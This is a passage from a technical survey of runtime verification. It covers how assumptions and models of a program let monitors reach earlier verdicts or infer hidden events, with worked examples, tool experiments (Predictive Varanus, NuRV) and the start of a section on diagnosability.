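The reason is that "no undetectable violations" allows every correct run. A prefix proves a violation under an assumption only if no correct run that the assumption allows begins with it. If all correct runs are allowed, the only prefixes that prove violations are the bad prefixes, which prove them without the assumption. To make another violation detectable, an assumption has to exclude some correct runs. The two-asks assumption excludes the correct runs in which the owner ignores one request, receives another and then approves, so a second *ask* becomes evidence of a violation.

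Camerlo and Dagnino (2026), in *The Complexity of Being Monitorable*, suggest the interior of the boundary, or some notion of its size, as a measure of how far a requirement is from being monitorable. But this size is a poor guide to how much one must assume. If the four kinds of event are equally likely at every step, independent of earlier events, the interior of the boundary in the worked example has probability 3/16 (3/4 for a first event other than *approve*, times 1/4 for an *ask*). For the rule about requests, it has probability 1. Yet assuming that this rule holds, which is assuming the answer, would exclude only runs of total probability zero, because *approve* happens infinitely often with probability 1. The two-asks assumption would exclude almost every run.

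### The search for a weakest assumption

Henzinger and Saraç leave two questions for future work, namely what structure the weakest assumptions that make a requirement monitorable have, and when these assumptions are unique. No later paper appears to settle either question. Saraç's doctoral thesis, *A Monitoring-Oriented Theory and Classification of Quantitative Specifications* (2025), instead studies requirements with numerical values.

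If any set of runs may serve as an assumption, though, a requirement P that is not monitorable by itself has no weakest assumption that makes it monitorable. Suppose P is monitorable under A. Then A excludes some run f, since P is not monitorable when nothing is excluded. We can show that P is still monitorable if we allow f as well. Take a prefix that settles P under A. If f does not begin with this prefix, it still settles P. If f does begin with it, some run in A does too, and we can follow that run until it differs from f. The longer prefix rules out f, so it settles P. The only new prefixes are those that belong to f alone, and they settle P because f is their only continuation. So any assumption that makes P monitorable can be weakened further. The same is true if assumptions must be expressible in LTL, since we can choose f so that LTL also expresses the larger assumption.

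The two-asks assumption can also be weakened in larger steps. Suppose the owner blocks the program for good after three unanswered requests, or after a hundred. The rule about requests remains monitorable under any such limit, because the program could always ask that many times in a row. Each higher limit gives a weaker assumption, so no limit gives the weakest one. But if we know only that the owner has some limit, the rule is no longer monitorable. However many requests have gone unanswered, the limit may be higher, so the owner may still answer every later request or never answer again.

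Among co-safety assumptions, the weakest one that makes P monitorable is "clear ahead". Once a run has confirmed a co-safety assumption, the assumption allows every continuation. If an ugly prefix is still possible at that point, the run may go through it, and the assumption can't help the monitor because it no longer rules out any continuations. Every co-safety assumption that makes P monitorable must therefore exclude these runs, which are exactly the ones "clear ahead" removes. It follows that only the empty co-safety assumption makes the rule about requests monitorable.

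### Assumptions that no record can refute

Another drawback of "no undetectable violations" and "no undetectable satisfactions" is that both are liveness properties. If a finite prefix can continue to a correct run, "no undetectable violations" allows that run. If it cannot, the prefix is bad and the assumption allows all its continuations. Every finite prefix is therefore consistent with the assumption, and a similar argument works for "no undetectable satisfactions".

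A monitor can never discover that a liveness assumption is false. *Ain't No Stoppin' Us Monitoring Now* (Ciccone, Dagnino and Ferrando, 2022) proves that a requirement and its closure have exactly the same bad prefixes. Observation can therefore refute an assumption only by refuting its closure, and the closure of a liveness property excludes nothing, so the monitor can never give the out-of-model verdict, which reports that no allowed run fits the record.

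In the worked example, a monitor that assumes "no undetectable violations" reports satisfaction after *other*, *ask*. If approvals later stop, this verdict is wrong, but no later event will reveal that. The two-asks assumption is a safety property, so any failure of it eventually shows. If the owner approves something after *ask*, *ask*, the monitor will already have reported a violation, but the *approve* proves that the assumption behind the report was false. A liveness assumption needs support from outside the run, such as a proof about the program's code.

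Where no such support exists, Ciccone and colleagues' method works without an assumption. It runs one monitor for the closure of P, which detects every violation that a prefix can prove, and another for the interior of P, which detects every satisfaction that a prefix can prove. The combined monitor stops once neither verdict is possible. In the worked example, it would stop without a verdict after *other*, *ask* and reach a correct verdict on every other run by the second event. Ciccone and colleagues built prototypes of these monitors for LTL.

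### Fewer counters

Assumptions can also reduce the resources a monitor needs when a requirement is already monitorable. The monitors described so far need only finitely many states, but some requirements call for counting without an upper limit. Suppose the program's deletions must never outnumber the owner's approvals, and the approvals must never outnumber the program's requests. A monitor can check this with two counters, which are integer registers that it can increase by one, decrease by one and compare with zero. One counter holds the surplus of *approve* over *delete*, and the other the surplus of *ask* over *approve*. The monitor reports a violation as soon as either surplus would become negative.

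Henzinger and Sarac study the general case, a chain of k such comparisons among k + 1 kinds of event. A monitor can check the chain with k counters but no fewer. If we assume that the first l comparisons hold, the monitor has to check only the others, and k − l counters suffice. In the file-clearing program, the monitor would need one counter instead of two if approvals came from a service that never issues more of them than it has received requests.

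Monitoring the assumption takes l counters, so if it must be checked during the run, the total is still k. The full saving is available only when the system's design guarantees the assumption. Otherwise, the work can still be divided: the approval service counts its own requests and approvals, while the main monitor compares approvals with deletions.

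## Earlier verdicts from a model of the program

A program's code is one source of assumptions that hold by design, because it limits which events can follow which. Suppose a program opens a file, and every path through the code from that point leads to an instruction that closes it. An ordinary monitor for F *close* reports satisfaction when the *close* arrives, but a monitor that uses a model of the code can report it at the *open*. It can also report a violation if, before any *close*, the program enters a part of its code from which no path leads to one. An ordinary monitor would never report that violation, because it has no model of the code to rule out a later *close*.

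Using a model of the program to reach verdicts earlier is usually called predictive runtime verification. In *General Anticipatory Runtime Verification*, Hipler, Kallwies and colleagues call the ability to give a verdict as soon as it is inevitable "anticipation", and study it for monitors that process streams of data. Some other tools called "predictive", such as the one in *Predictive Monitoring against Pattern Regular Languages* (2023), instead look for bugs in other valid orders of the concurrent events that a program has already produced.

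### Predicting the next few events

Zhang, Leucker and Dong proposed a predictive version of three-valued LTL monitoring in 2012. According to *Predictive Runtime Verification of Stochastic Systems* (Babaee Cheshmeahmadrezaee, 2019), the monitor takes the record u, predicts a finite sequence v of further events, and evaluates the requirement on uv. Suppose the program has just produced *open*, and its code must now *read* once and then *close* before it can branch again. Then v is *read* followed by *close*, and uv already satisfies F *close*.

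The predictions come from static analysis, which examines the program's text without running it. A control-flow graph has a node for each block of instructions and an arrow wherever execution can pass from one block to another. A program dependence graph shows which branch outcomes and data each instruction depends on. Zhang and colleagues used the dependence graph to insert code into the program that emits the predicted events, or "predictive word", at runtime. The verdict is correct only if the program is bound to produce those events.

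They tested a prototype by looking for predictive words in large real projects, and concluded that the method was generally applicable to such projects. The test shows that prediction is possible in some places in real code, but not how many failures the method would predict. Yu, Chen and Dong (2014), in *A Predictive Runtime Verification Framework for Cyber-Physical Systems*, later built a similar prototype for software embedded in physical equipment.

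A finite prediction can only bring forward a verdict that an ordinary monitor would reach a few events later. If the program stays in a loop with no *open* after its last *close*, it will never open a file again. No finite prediction *v* can prove this, because an ordinary monitor would still treat an *open* after *v* as possible. To reach this verdict, a monitor needs a model of the program's whole future.

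### Between model checking and monitoring

Leucker's *Sliding between model checking and runtime verification* (2012) gives a definition that covers the whole future. The monitor gives the usual three verdicts but considers only the continuations that the model allows. In Henzinger and Sarac's terms, the model's runs are the assumption A, and the monitor reports whether the record determines whether the requirement holds under A.

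Suppose the model is exact, so that it allows the program's runs and no others. Before the first event, the record is empty, so every run of the program is still possible. The verdict is then "satisfied" exactly when all the program's runs satisfy the requirement, which is what model checking determines. Building the monitor is therefore at least as hard as model checking, which is often too hard for a real program because every combination of values of the program's variables is a separate state.

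Leucker's solution is an over-approximation, a model that allows every run the program can produce and perhaps others. The thesis *Pink states for runtime verification* uses a control-flow graph as its example. Because the graph ignores the values of variables, it is much smaller than an exact model, but it allows both branches of every condition, including branches the program never takes.

The choice of over-approximation determines how much of the analysis happens before the run. A monitor with an exact model of the program solves the model-checking problem before it starts, while a monitor whose model allows every sequence of events is an ordinary monitor. In between, an engineer can add detail to the model to get earlier verdicts or remove detail to reduce the monitor's overhead.

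### Building the monitor

Leucker's construction adds a finite-state model M to the ordinary construction for an LTL requirement P:

1. Build two Büchi automata, one that accepts the runs that satisfy P and one that accepts the runs that violate P.
2. Combine each automaton with M. Each state of a combination is a pair, made up of a state of M and a state of the automaton. A pair can move on an event only if both of its members can.
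3. Find the live pairs, meaning those from which M can produce some infinite sequence that the automaton accepts. A pair is live if it can reach a cycle that passes through an accepting state.
4. As events arrive, keep track of the pairs that each combination could have reached.
5. Report "violated" if the combination for satisfying runs has no live pair left, "satisfied" if the combination for violating runs has none left, and "undecided" if both still have one.

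A precomputed deterministic monitor can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula, as before, and exponential in the size of the model. Computing the sets of pairs as events arrive avoids building the parts of the monitor that the record never reaches.

One example is a program that may wait any length of time before it opens a file. It then reads the file at most once, closes it, and waits forever.

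| State of the model | Possible events |
|---|---|
| idle | *wait* (stay idle), *open* (go to opened) |
| opened | *read* (go to finished), *close* (go to done) |
| finished | *close* (go to done) |
| done | *wait* (stay done) |

Let the requirement be F *close*. The automaton for violating runs needs only one state, with a self-loop on every event except *close*. After *open*, this state is paired with M's state "opened". The pair can't take *close*, because the automaton has no transition for it. A *read* leads to "finished", where M allows only *close*, which the automaton again blocks. No infinite sequence is therefore possible from the pair with "opened", so that pair is not live and the monitor reports satisfaction.

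| Record | Can F *close* still hold? | Can it still fail? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| *wait* | yes | yes, if the program waits forever | undecided |
| *wait*, *open* | yes | no | satisfied |
| *wait*, *close* | no | no | out-of-model |

The last record does not fit the model, since the program cannot close a file that it has not opened. Under Leucker's definition, such a record counts as both satisfying and violating the property, because any statement about all the members of an empty set is true. A practical monitor therefore needs a separate out-of-model verdict. As Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta (2021) point out, a monitor built from an assumption can also check whether the record follows that assumption. Their approach also covers systems in which some events may be hidden, where the monitor has to track every state that the model could be in.

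### Extra runs and missing runs

An over-approximation never causes a false verdict if the monitor receives the events correctly, because the program's actual run is always among the model's runs. The extra runs can only delay a verdict. For example, if the model contains a branch on which the program never closes the file, F *close* stays undecided until the program has passed that branch, even if the program could never have taken it. On a record that fits the model, the predictive monitor still reaches any verdict no later than the ordinary one does.

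A model that omits real runs is more dangerous. Suppose a disk error can interrupt the *read*, after which the program waits forever without closing the file. If the model leaves out disk errors, the monitor wrongly reports at the *open* that the file will be closed. The next *wait* then gives a record that doesn't fit the model, so the monitor can withdraw its earlier verdict, but someone may already have acted on it. Static analysis can easily produce such a model if it overlooks exceptions, other threads or code that the program loads while running.

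A model based on past runs can omit behavior that has not yet occurred. Babaee Cheshmeahmadrezaee's method builds a probabilistic model from sampled executions and estimates how likely the program is to satisfy or violate a requirement within a chosen number of steps. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (2025) proposes that a language model suggest likely continuations, with the monitor falling back on ordinary verdicts when the suggestions are unreliable. Both kinds of prediction can be useful, but neither guarantees what will happen in every continuation.

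### Loops that never end

Loops are a common source of extra runs. Suppose the program reads a file of at most 1,000 lines with one *read* per line. A control-flow graph does not record how many lines are left, so its loop can continue forever. In the table for the model above, *read* would now lead from "opened" back to "opened". The model then allows the run *open*, *read*, *read*, *read*, …, which violates F *close*. The real program cannot produce this run, but because the model allows it, the verdict stays undecided until *close* arrives, which is no earlier than without the model.

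Such loops prevent the monitor only from reporting that something will happen. If no path in the model leads to *delete*, the monitor can still report that the program will never delete anything.

One way to remove the endless run is to include the number of lines left in the model's states, which adds about a thousand states. A fairness condition needs fewer states. It excludes runs that stay in a loop forever when they could leave it. In the example, the condition could be that a run visits "idle" or "done" infinitely often. An endless series of reads then no longer counts as a run of the model, so the monitor again reports satisfaction at the *open*. Before the *open*, the verdict is still undecided, because waiting forever in "idle" meets the condition.

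Leucker's models have no fairness conditions, so any infinite path through them counts as a run. With a fairness condition, the search for live pairs in step 3 would have to find a cycle that meets both that condition and the automaton's acceptance condition.

The verdict is correct only if the real loop ends. A fairness condition like this one is a liveness assumption, so no finite record can refute it. If the "file" is really a live data feed that never stops, the monitor's report of satisfaction will be false, yet each further *read* will fit the model. An engineer should therefore add the condition only if a separate argument shows that the loop terminates. Here, it terminates because the number of remaining lines keeps falling.

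### Systems with several models

Engineers often have a model of each component of a system but none of the whole. *Bridging the gap between single- and multi-model predictive runtime verification* (Ferrando, Cardoso and colleagues, 2022) proposes two ways to use such models. The paper assumes that no two components share an event and that a common clock orders all events.

The centralized method combines the models of all the components named in the requirement and allows their events to interleave in any order. Real components usually coordinate. For example, a robot's wheels may move only after its controller sends an instruction. The combined model leaves out this coordination and so over-approximates the system's behavior, which means the method's verdicts are correct but may come late.

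Unrestricted interleaving also brings back the problem of endless loops. Suppose the program that opens and closes a file runs next to a clock that emits *tick*. The combined model allows *open*, *tick*, *tick*, *tick*, …, in which the file program never takes another step. F *close* therefore stays undecided after *open*, although the file program's own model would settle it. Ferrando and colleagues describe the same effect in a simulated Mars rover. A monitor reaches a verdict with a model of the wheels alone but not with the combined model, because there the wheels may stay idle forever. They note that one can add a fairness condition if the system justifies it.

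The compositional method avoids the combined model where it can. It splits a requirement at "and" and "or", gives each part to a monitor with only the models that part needs, and combines the verdicts. It cannot split a requirement such as p U q this way, because the order of p and q matters.

The compositional method can give earlier verdicts, but they may depend on a hidden fairness assumption. In the example with the clock, a monitor that has only the file program's model reports satisfaction at the *open*, because every run of that model reaches the *close*. If the operating system never lets the file program run again, the verdict is wrong. Splitting a property can also lose verdicts. "F *close* or G ¬*close*" is true of every run, but separate monitors for its two halves would both start undecided.

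In Ferrando and colleagues' experiments, the time needed to build a centralized monitor grew exponentially with the length of the requirement. The time needed to build the compositional monitor stayed roughly constant because its individual parts stayed short. Once built, all the monitors took time proportional to the number of events. They processed about 50,000 events in less than 20 seconds, on requirements chosen to never produce a verdict so that the monitors could not stop early.

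### Predictive Varanus

*Predictive Varanus* (Ferrando, Luckcuck and Ribeiro, 2026) combines prediction with a check that the system follows its model. The model is written in Communicating Sequential Processes (CSP), a process algebra for describing the order in which components may perform and share events. Many engineers already write such models during design, so the monitor can reuse them.

Each event first goes to Varanus, an earlier tool that rejects any event the CSP model does not allow at that point. If Varanus accepts the event, a predictive LTL monitor uses the construction with two combined automata to check which continuations the same model still allows. The possible outputs are "rejected", "satisfied", "violated" and "undecided". A rejection means that the system has departed from the model, so the model can no longer be used for prediction, but the system may not have violated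 the LTL requirement. For models that can halt, the translation adds endless *skip* events after the last real one so that every run is infinite.

The main test used a simulated rover that measures radiation at five waypoints in a nuclear waste store. The rover continues after a green reading but must return to the entry point and abort the mission after an orange or red one. Ferrando and colleagues compared where in the sequence of events the monitor gave its verdict with where the outcome became explicit.

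| Mission | Requirement | Verdict | Verdict at event | Explicit at event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no hazard | the mission is eventually complete | satisfied | 25 | 25 |
| no hazard | the rover moves to all five waypoints | satisfied | 17 | 25 |
| red reading | the mission is eventually complete | violated | 9 | 11 |
| red reading | every hazard leads to an abort | satisfied | 10 | 11 |
| orange reading | the mission is eventually complete | violated | 13 | 15 |

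The model contributes little to the largest gain, eight events. That gain is measured against the end of the mission, and an ordinary three-valued monitor would also report that the rover has covered all the waypoints once it sees the last of the five moves. The violations are better evidence for the value of prediction, even though they are reported only two events early. Without a model, a monitor could never report that the mission will not be completed, because a completion event might always follow. The model lets it report this at the hazardous reading, since every path from there leads to an abort.

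These predictions hold only while the rover behaves as the model describes. If it drives on to another waypoint after a red reading, Varanus rejects that move, and the earlier prediction that the mission would fail is no longer justified. The monitor also cannot predict a broken wheel or a faulty sensor if the model does not include it. The theory of predictability deals with the separate question of how much warning a model can guarantee before every fault.

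Over 27 runs with the rover, monitoring took an average of 1.84 milliseconds per event, most of it spent on prediction. Ferrando and colleagues generated densely connected models of increasing size to see how this time grows.

| States in the model | Preparation | Prediction, per event |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 seconds | 0.2 milliseconds |
| 50 | 1.8 seconds | 7.6 milliseconds |
| 100 | 25 seconds | 65 milliseconds |
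| 200 | about 390 seconds | 700 to 760 milliseconds |

Checking whether events fit the model took less than a millisecond per event at every model size tested, and the length of the run made little difference. But with a 200-state model, the predictive part of the monitor would fall behind a system that produces even two events per second, and its warnings would arrive late. Ferrando and colleagues attribute this to their prototype and suggest replacing its predictive part with a faster one. The models in this test are unusually dense, so real models of the same size may also take less time.

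Another test used artificial runs in which one event fixes the outcome and a forced sequence of events follows before the outcome becomes explicit. With 1, 5, 10 and 20 forced events, the verdict came 2, 6, 11 and 21 events early. This confirms that the monitor gives its verdict as soon as the outcome is fixed, but the test's design determined how early that was. In a real system, how early the verdict comes depends on how long the program continues after its last relevant choice, and on whether the model is detailed enough to show that no choice remains.

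## Inferring unseen events from a model, and noticing when the model is wrong

A predictive monitor uses a model to rule out possible futures. It can also use the model to rule out possible pasts, which helps when a requirement refers to something the monitor cannot observe.

Engineers already infer unseen events informally. In *Assumption-Based Runtime Verification with Partial Observability and Resets*, Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta describe a device whose boot failures nobody can observe directly. The usual workaround is to require that an indicator light blink and then turn steady within a certain time. This makes sense only if the light works and turns steady after a successful boot, but the requirement includes neither condition. Assumption-based runtime verification puts these assumptions into an explicit model, so the requirement can refer to the boot failure itself. Bollig groups this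 kind of monitoring with fault diagnosis because both depend on what one can infer from a partly observed execution.

### Events that look alike

In this approach, each observation partially describes one step. It may show that p is true but not whether q is, or it may show only that the system has taken a step. So when an event is hidden, its position in the record is still known.

Suppose the monitor of the file-clearing program can see *ask* and *delete* but not the owner's answers, so it records both *approve* and *other* as *unseen*. The requirement is still that no *delete* happens before an *approve*. Without a model, the monitor could never report satisfaction, because every *unseen* might be an *other*. It could report a violation only if a *delete* came before the first *unseen*.

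Now add a model with four rules:

- The owner approves only in direct response to an *ask*.
- The event after an *ask* is the owner's answer, which is *approve* for yes and *other* for no.
- The owner refuses at most one request.
- After an *approve*, the program never asks again.

After *ask*, *unseen*, *delete*, the monitor still cannot determine whether the program had permission. If the program now asks again, the fourth rule implies that the unseen event two steps earlier was not the owner's approval of the first request, so the *delete* broke the permission rule.

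If the second *ask* instead comes without a *delete* before it, the owner must have refused the first request. The owner cannot refuse another, so the next event will be an *approve*, and the monitor can report satisfaction before it happens.

### Two belief states

A belief state is the set of states the system could be in, given the record. The algorithm of Cimatti and colleagues extends Leucker's construction and keeps two belief states, one for the model combined with the requirement P and one for the model combined with the negation of P. At each observation, it replaces every state in both sets with the successors that fit the observation and still allow an infinite run. Unlike Leucker's models, the model here may include fairness conditions, which the infinite run must then meet.

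As before, the verdict is "undecided" while both sets are non-empty, "satisfied" if only the first is non-empty and "violated" if only the second is. If both are empty, the verdict is now "out-of-model".

This is how the belief states develop for the file-clearing program:

| Record | Possible states if P holds | Possible states if P fails | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ask* | waiting | waiting | undecided |
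| *ask*, *unseen* | approved, or refused | refused | undecided |
| *ask*, *unseen*, *delete* | approved | refused, file deleted | undecided |
| *ask*, *unseen*, *delete*, *ask* | none | waiting again, file deleted | violated |
| *ask*, *unseen*, *ask* | waiting again | none | satisfied |
| *ask*, *delete* | none | none | out-of-model |

In the second row, "approved" is missing from the third column because an *approve* with no earlier *delete* permanently settles the rule. In the fifth row, "waiting again" is missing from that column because only an *approve* can follow.

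The algorithm stores each belief state as a Boolean formula, in a compact form called a binary decision diagram. Its memory use has a fixed limit, and the time per observation depends on the model and the requirement but not on the length of the record.

Ordinary monitors for "P and A" and "if A, then P" are no substitute when events are hidden, because their input would have to show whether each *unseen* was an *approve*. The verdict depends on all the runs that fit the record, but an LTL formula is evaluated on only one run at a time.

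### Resetting a monitor without losing its history

A monitor whose verdicts are final keeps reporting a violation forever, even after an operator has repaired the fault. Restarting the monitor would allow new verdicts but would erase everything it had inferred about the system's state.

The monitors of Cimatti and colleagues accept a reset signal along with any observation. After a reset, the monitor evaluates the requirement from that observation onward but keeps its information about what happened earlier. Their example requires that p never occurs and assumes that p occurs at most once.

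| Observation | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| no p | undecided | the one allowed p may still come |
| p | violated | p has occurred |
| no p | violated | the verdict is final |
| no p, with reset | satisfied | only events from here on count, and the one allowed p is in the past |
| p | out-of-model | a second p contradicts the assumption |

A monitor restarted from scratch would have gone back to "undecided" and then reported the second p as another violation, without revealing that the assumption was false.

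To reset, the algorithm takes the union of the two belief states, one containing the states possible if P holds and the other those possible if P fails. Every run either satisfies or violates P, so the union contains every state that the record and the model allow. The algorithm then moves this set forward by one step and begins checking P and its negation again from there.

*Assumption-Based Runtime Verification of Finite- and Infinite-State Systems* (Tian, 2022) gives another reason to keep the history. A second fault may happen before the operator resets the monitor after the first, so the evidence for it may lie in the observations before the reset. Resetting the monitor at every step makes it report whether the requirement holds at the current moment, which suits requirements about the past, such as "the owner has approved at some point".

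### A false assumption that fits the record

Tian calls models "assumptions" because real systems may behave differently from their models. The out-of-model verdict detects some of these differences. If the requirement is simply "true", the monitor only checks whether the record fits the model. It reports "satisfied" while the record fits and "out-of-model" as soon as it does not.

But a system can break its model's rules and still produce a record that the model allows. Suppose the owner of the file-clearing program refuses two requests, contrary to the third rule, and the program then deletes a file anyway.

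| Actual event | Recorded as | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| *ask* | *ask* | undecided |
| *other* (first refusal) | *unseen* | undecided |
| *ask* | *ask* | satisfied |
| *other* (second refusal) | *unseen* | satisfied |
| *delete* | *delete* | satisfied |

The last verdict is wrong because the program has just deleted a file without permission. The monitor cannot detect the error from this record, since it would have received the same record if the owner had approved the second request. A third *ask* would show that the assumption is false, but a program that ignores refusals may never ask again.

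The rule that the owner refuses at most one request is a safety property. If the monitor saw every event, it would eventually detect any violation of such a rule. When events are hidden, it can detect a violation only if no allowed run could have produced the same record, which may never happen.

Even when an out-of-model verdict does arrive, it does not identify which part of the model was false.

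Cimatti and colleagues point out that strengthening an assumption can only make the verdicts more specific. An undecided verdict may become final, and a final one may become out-of-model, but "satisfied" never becomes "violated" or the reverse. An engineer who doubts one rule can therefore run a second monitor without it. If the second monitor reaches the same final verdict, that verdict does not depend on the doubtful rule. In the example, a monitor without the limit on refusals would stay undecided throughout, so the report of satisfaction depended on that limit. Only evidence from outside the record can show whether the limit is true.

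### The NuRV experiments

Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta built the method into NuRV, an extension of the model checker nuXmv. One of their tests models a bottling line using twelve yes-or-no variables. A belt carries bottles through three positions. One machine adds a red ingredient at the first position, another adds a green one at the second, and every bottle that stops at the third must contain both. A hidden fault can make a filling operation fail.

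In one run, a fault happened at step 4. The monitor with the model reported a violation at step 6, when the bottle was still at the first position, because under the model the missing ingredient could not be added later. Without the model, the monitor reported the violation at step 10, after the bottle had reached the third position. The earlier warning would let a factory remove the bottle and save the second ingredient.

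Tian also monitors this line for the requirement that no fault occurs. This requirement involves only hidden variables, so an ordinary monitor could never evaluate it. A monitor that uses the model can prove a fault when it observes a bottle without its red ingredient.

In a broader test, Cimatti and colleagues used 55 standard LTL requirements from Matthew Dwyer's collection, many of which involve a response s to some event p. They assumed that s begins at most twice, so after s has begun and ended twice, any later p must go unanswered. They compared monitors with and without this assumption on 500 random runs of 50 steps that obeyed it.

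| Result | Requirements, out of 55 |
|---|---|
| some verdicts came earlier with the assumption | 15 |
| of these, monitorable only with the assumption | 8 |
| of these, verdicts came earlier in more than 50 of the 500 runs | 5 |

The two smaller groups do not overlap, so the assumption made a difference in at most a tenth of the runs for each of the eight newly monitorable requirements. A requirement can become monitorable and still rarely get a verdict. Cimatti and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may look artificial, so the figure of 15 out of 55 is not an estimate of how often real knowledge about a system would help.

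Processing all 500 runs took less than a second per requirement. NuRV can also translate its monitors into models that nuXmv can check. Cimatti and colleagues used this to search for runs on which the assumption lets the monitor reach a verdict earlier, and found that there is no limit to how much earlier the verdict can come.

NuRV generates monitors as separate programs for use outside the model checker. Fondazione Bruno Kessler's *NuRV* page lists seven output languages, including C, Java and Python. In *NuRV*, Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta (2019) compared the Java monitors with those of another tool, RV-Monitor. NuRV generated its monitors about 200 times faster, and they ran two to five times faster. The comparison covered ordinary monitoring, so it does not show how assumptions affect performance.

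### Systems with infinitely many states

Binary decision diagrams work for variables with finitely many values, but a temperature or an unbounded counter needs a different method. Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta developed one in *Assumption-Based Runtime Verification of Infinite-State Systems* (2021).

Their example is a water heater. At each step, the water warms by 10 to 20 degrees while the heater is on, up to 100, and cools by 10 to 20 degrees while it is off, down to 0. Only a permanent fault can turn the heater off. The monitor observes the temperature and the command that turns the heater on, but not the heater's state or the fault. The requirement is that the water eventually reaches 100 degrees after every such command.

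Suppose the temperature reads 0, then 20, then 10. The rise proves that the heater was on, and the fall proves that it then went off, so a fault must have occurred. Since the fault is permanent, the water will never reach the required 100 degrees, and the monitor reports a violation. Without the model, no record could settle whether this requirement is met. If the water must instead reach 100 degrees within seven steps, a temperature below 40 after four steps proves a violation, because the remaining three steps can add at most 60 degrees.

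If someone had poured cold water into the tank, the same three readings would have produced the same report of a violation, even though the heater was working. The next rise in temperature would soon reveal the error, because it would not fit a model in which the heater has failed for good.

Cimatti and colleagues give three ways to compute the verdict:

- The simplest is to add the whole record to the model and ask a model checker two questions: do all the remaining runs satisfy the requirement, and do they all violate it? If both answers are yes, no runs remain and the verdict is out-of-model. The problem grows with every observation.
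- A second method keeps the two belief states as arithmetic formulas. After each step, it removes the old values of the variables from the formulas and calls the model checker to find out whether any infinite run is still possible.
- The third method first looks for such a run with a cheaper search of limited depth, and reuses the results of earlier searches. It needs the full model checker only if this search fails.

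Once a belief state is empty, it stays empty, so if the limited search finds a run whenever one exists, the third method calls the full model checker at most twice per record, once for each belief state.

Checking both heater requirements on the three readings took 2.3 seconds with an optimized version of the first method, 13 seconds with the second and 0.9 seconds with the third. The first was faster than the second because the record was short and the first method computed only the last verdict. On longer records, the second was about ten times faster than the first, and the third was about ten times faster than the second. The third is still far slower than the finite-state method, which processed 25,000 observations in under a second. Cimatti and colleagues suggest using the third method for systems that send observations rarely, such as planetary rovers. Tian notes that no algorithm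 can always compute the verdict for infinite-state systems in general.

### Hidden faults and uncertain times

In real-time systems, a monitor may know that an event happened but not exactly when. *Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability* describes each observation by what happened, a time interval and a number of occurrences, such as "one *stop* between times 8 and 10". The belief states contain possible clock readings and model states.

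One test concerns a conveyor belt that stops at a station while a machine works on an item. The work normally takes 8 to 10 time units, but after a hidden, permanent fault it takes 7 to 9. The requirement is that no fault ever happens. Suppose the monitor receives these observations, along with one of the item moving on between the two tasks:

| Event | Time |
|---|---|
| first *start* | 1 |
| first *stop* | between 8 and 10 |
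| second *start* | between 10 and 12 |
| second *stop* | between 16 and 18 |

There must have been a fault, even though each task, considered separately, could have taken a normal 8 time units. Without a fault, the first *stop* would have come at 9 or later, so the second *start* would have come at 11 or later and the second *stop* at 19 or later. But the record puts the second *stop* at 18 at the latest.

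In 1,000 simulated runs of a faulty belt, with each measured time uncertain by two units, the monitor needed between 2 and 77 observations to prove the fault. Two observations were enough in 93 runs. The number varied widely because a faulty belt sometimes takes a normal amount of time.

A second test, in which the monitor saw every event, measured how much earlier it reached verdicts with an assumption about timing. Ten events follow one another at intervals of 50 to 100 time units, and the last must come within 675 units of the first. When the monitor assumed these intervals, it reached a verdict before the last event in 522 of 1,000 random runs, and by the last event in all of them. Without the assumption, it reached a verdict before the last event in 33 runs and never reported satisfaction, because the first event might occur again without the last following in time.

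Hidden events also slow monitoring, since the set of possible states grows with each one and shrinks again when a visible event arrives. In a similar sequence of 100 events, 40 of them hidden, the longest delay was 116 microseconds, rising to 32 milliseconds with 5,000 hidden events in a row. The size of the model mattered more. In a scheduling problem with two jobs, the model had 14 locations (the states of the automaton, leaving aside its clocks) and the slowest response took 0.1 milliseconds. With nine jobs, it had 14,336 locations and the slowest response took 1.3 seconds.

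### How many steps until it happens

A monitor that receives no resets evaluates its requirement only from the start of the run. Kallwies and colleagues call this initial monitoring and contrast it with recurrent monitoring, which checks whether a property holds at each step, such as whether a robot is too close to an object.

Their anticipatory recurrent monitors also report a pair of numbers, the fewest and the most steps until the property next holds. Suppose the property is that a *delete* is happening, and that in the model a *delete* needs an *approve* and follows it one to three steps later. Right after an *approve*, the output is (1, 3), so the owner has at least one step to copy the file. Before any *approve*, it is (2, ∞), since the owner may never approve anything. The output (0, 0) means that the property holds now, and (∞, ∞) means that it will never hold again.

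The monitor computes these pairs in advance by searching its state graph. A state where the property holds gets (0, 0). For any other state, the first number (the fewest steps) is one more than the smallest first number among its successors, and the second (the most steps) is one more than their largest second number. If the run can loop forever without the property holding, the second number is infinite.

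If the observations leave several states possible, the monitor takes the smallest first number and the largest second number from those states' pairs. When an *unseen* event may have been an *approve* or an *other*, the output is therefore (1, ∞).

Assumptions narrow these ranges. In an example from Kallwies and colleagues, q must hold one step after every p, and the monitored property always holds one step after p is false. The monitor cannot observe whether p is true at the first step, but it observes that q is false at the second. p must therefore have been false at the first step, so the property holds at the second. The monitor outputs (0, 0), whereas without the assumption it would output (0, ∞).

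If a requirement refers to an unlimited future, recurrent monitoring may need unlimited memory, because the answers for many earlier steps can remain open at once. Kallwies and colleagues therefore recommend recurrent monitoring mainly for requirements about the past and a fixed number of future steps. They left the implementation for later work.

In *Symbolic Runtime Verification for Monitoring under Uncertainties and Assumptions*, Kallwies, Leucker and Sánchez (2022) built a prototype for a related problem, in which the monitor processes data streams with imprecise or missing values. The monitor keeps formulas about the unknown values, and in general these formulas keep growing. For Boolean values and linear algebra, however, it can simplify them so that memory use stays constant and still reach every conclusion it could have drawn from the full record. Kallwies and colleagues tested the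 prototype on software for testing car emissions and on heart-rate monitoring.

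## Diagnosability and predictability: whether a verdict is sure to come

A model of the system can let a monitor prove that a hidden fault has happened, but neither the model nor monitorability guarantees that the monitor will ever reach a proof. Monitorability only requires that a verdict stay possible. An engineer who needs an alarm after every fault usually requires diagnosability, which Meera Sampath and colleagues defined in 1995 for what control engineers call discrete-event systems.

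Such a system has a known model with finitely many states. Some of its events are visible and the others are hidden, including the fault. A hidden event adds nothing to the record, not even an *unseen*, so the observer cannot count the system's steps. The observer has to work out from the visible events alone whether the fault has happened.

### One edge makes the difference

Suppose each *approve* should allow the file-clearing program to delete one file. The fault is a hidden event, *jam*, which stops the permission from expiring.

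| State of the model | Possible events |
|---|---|
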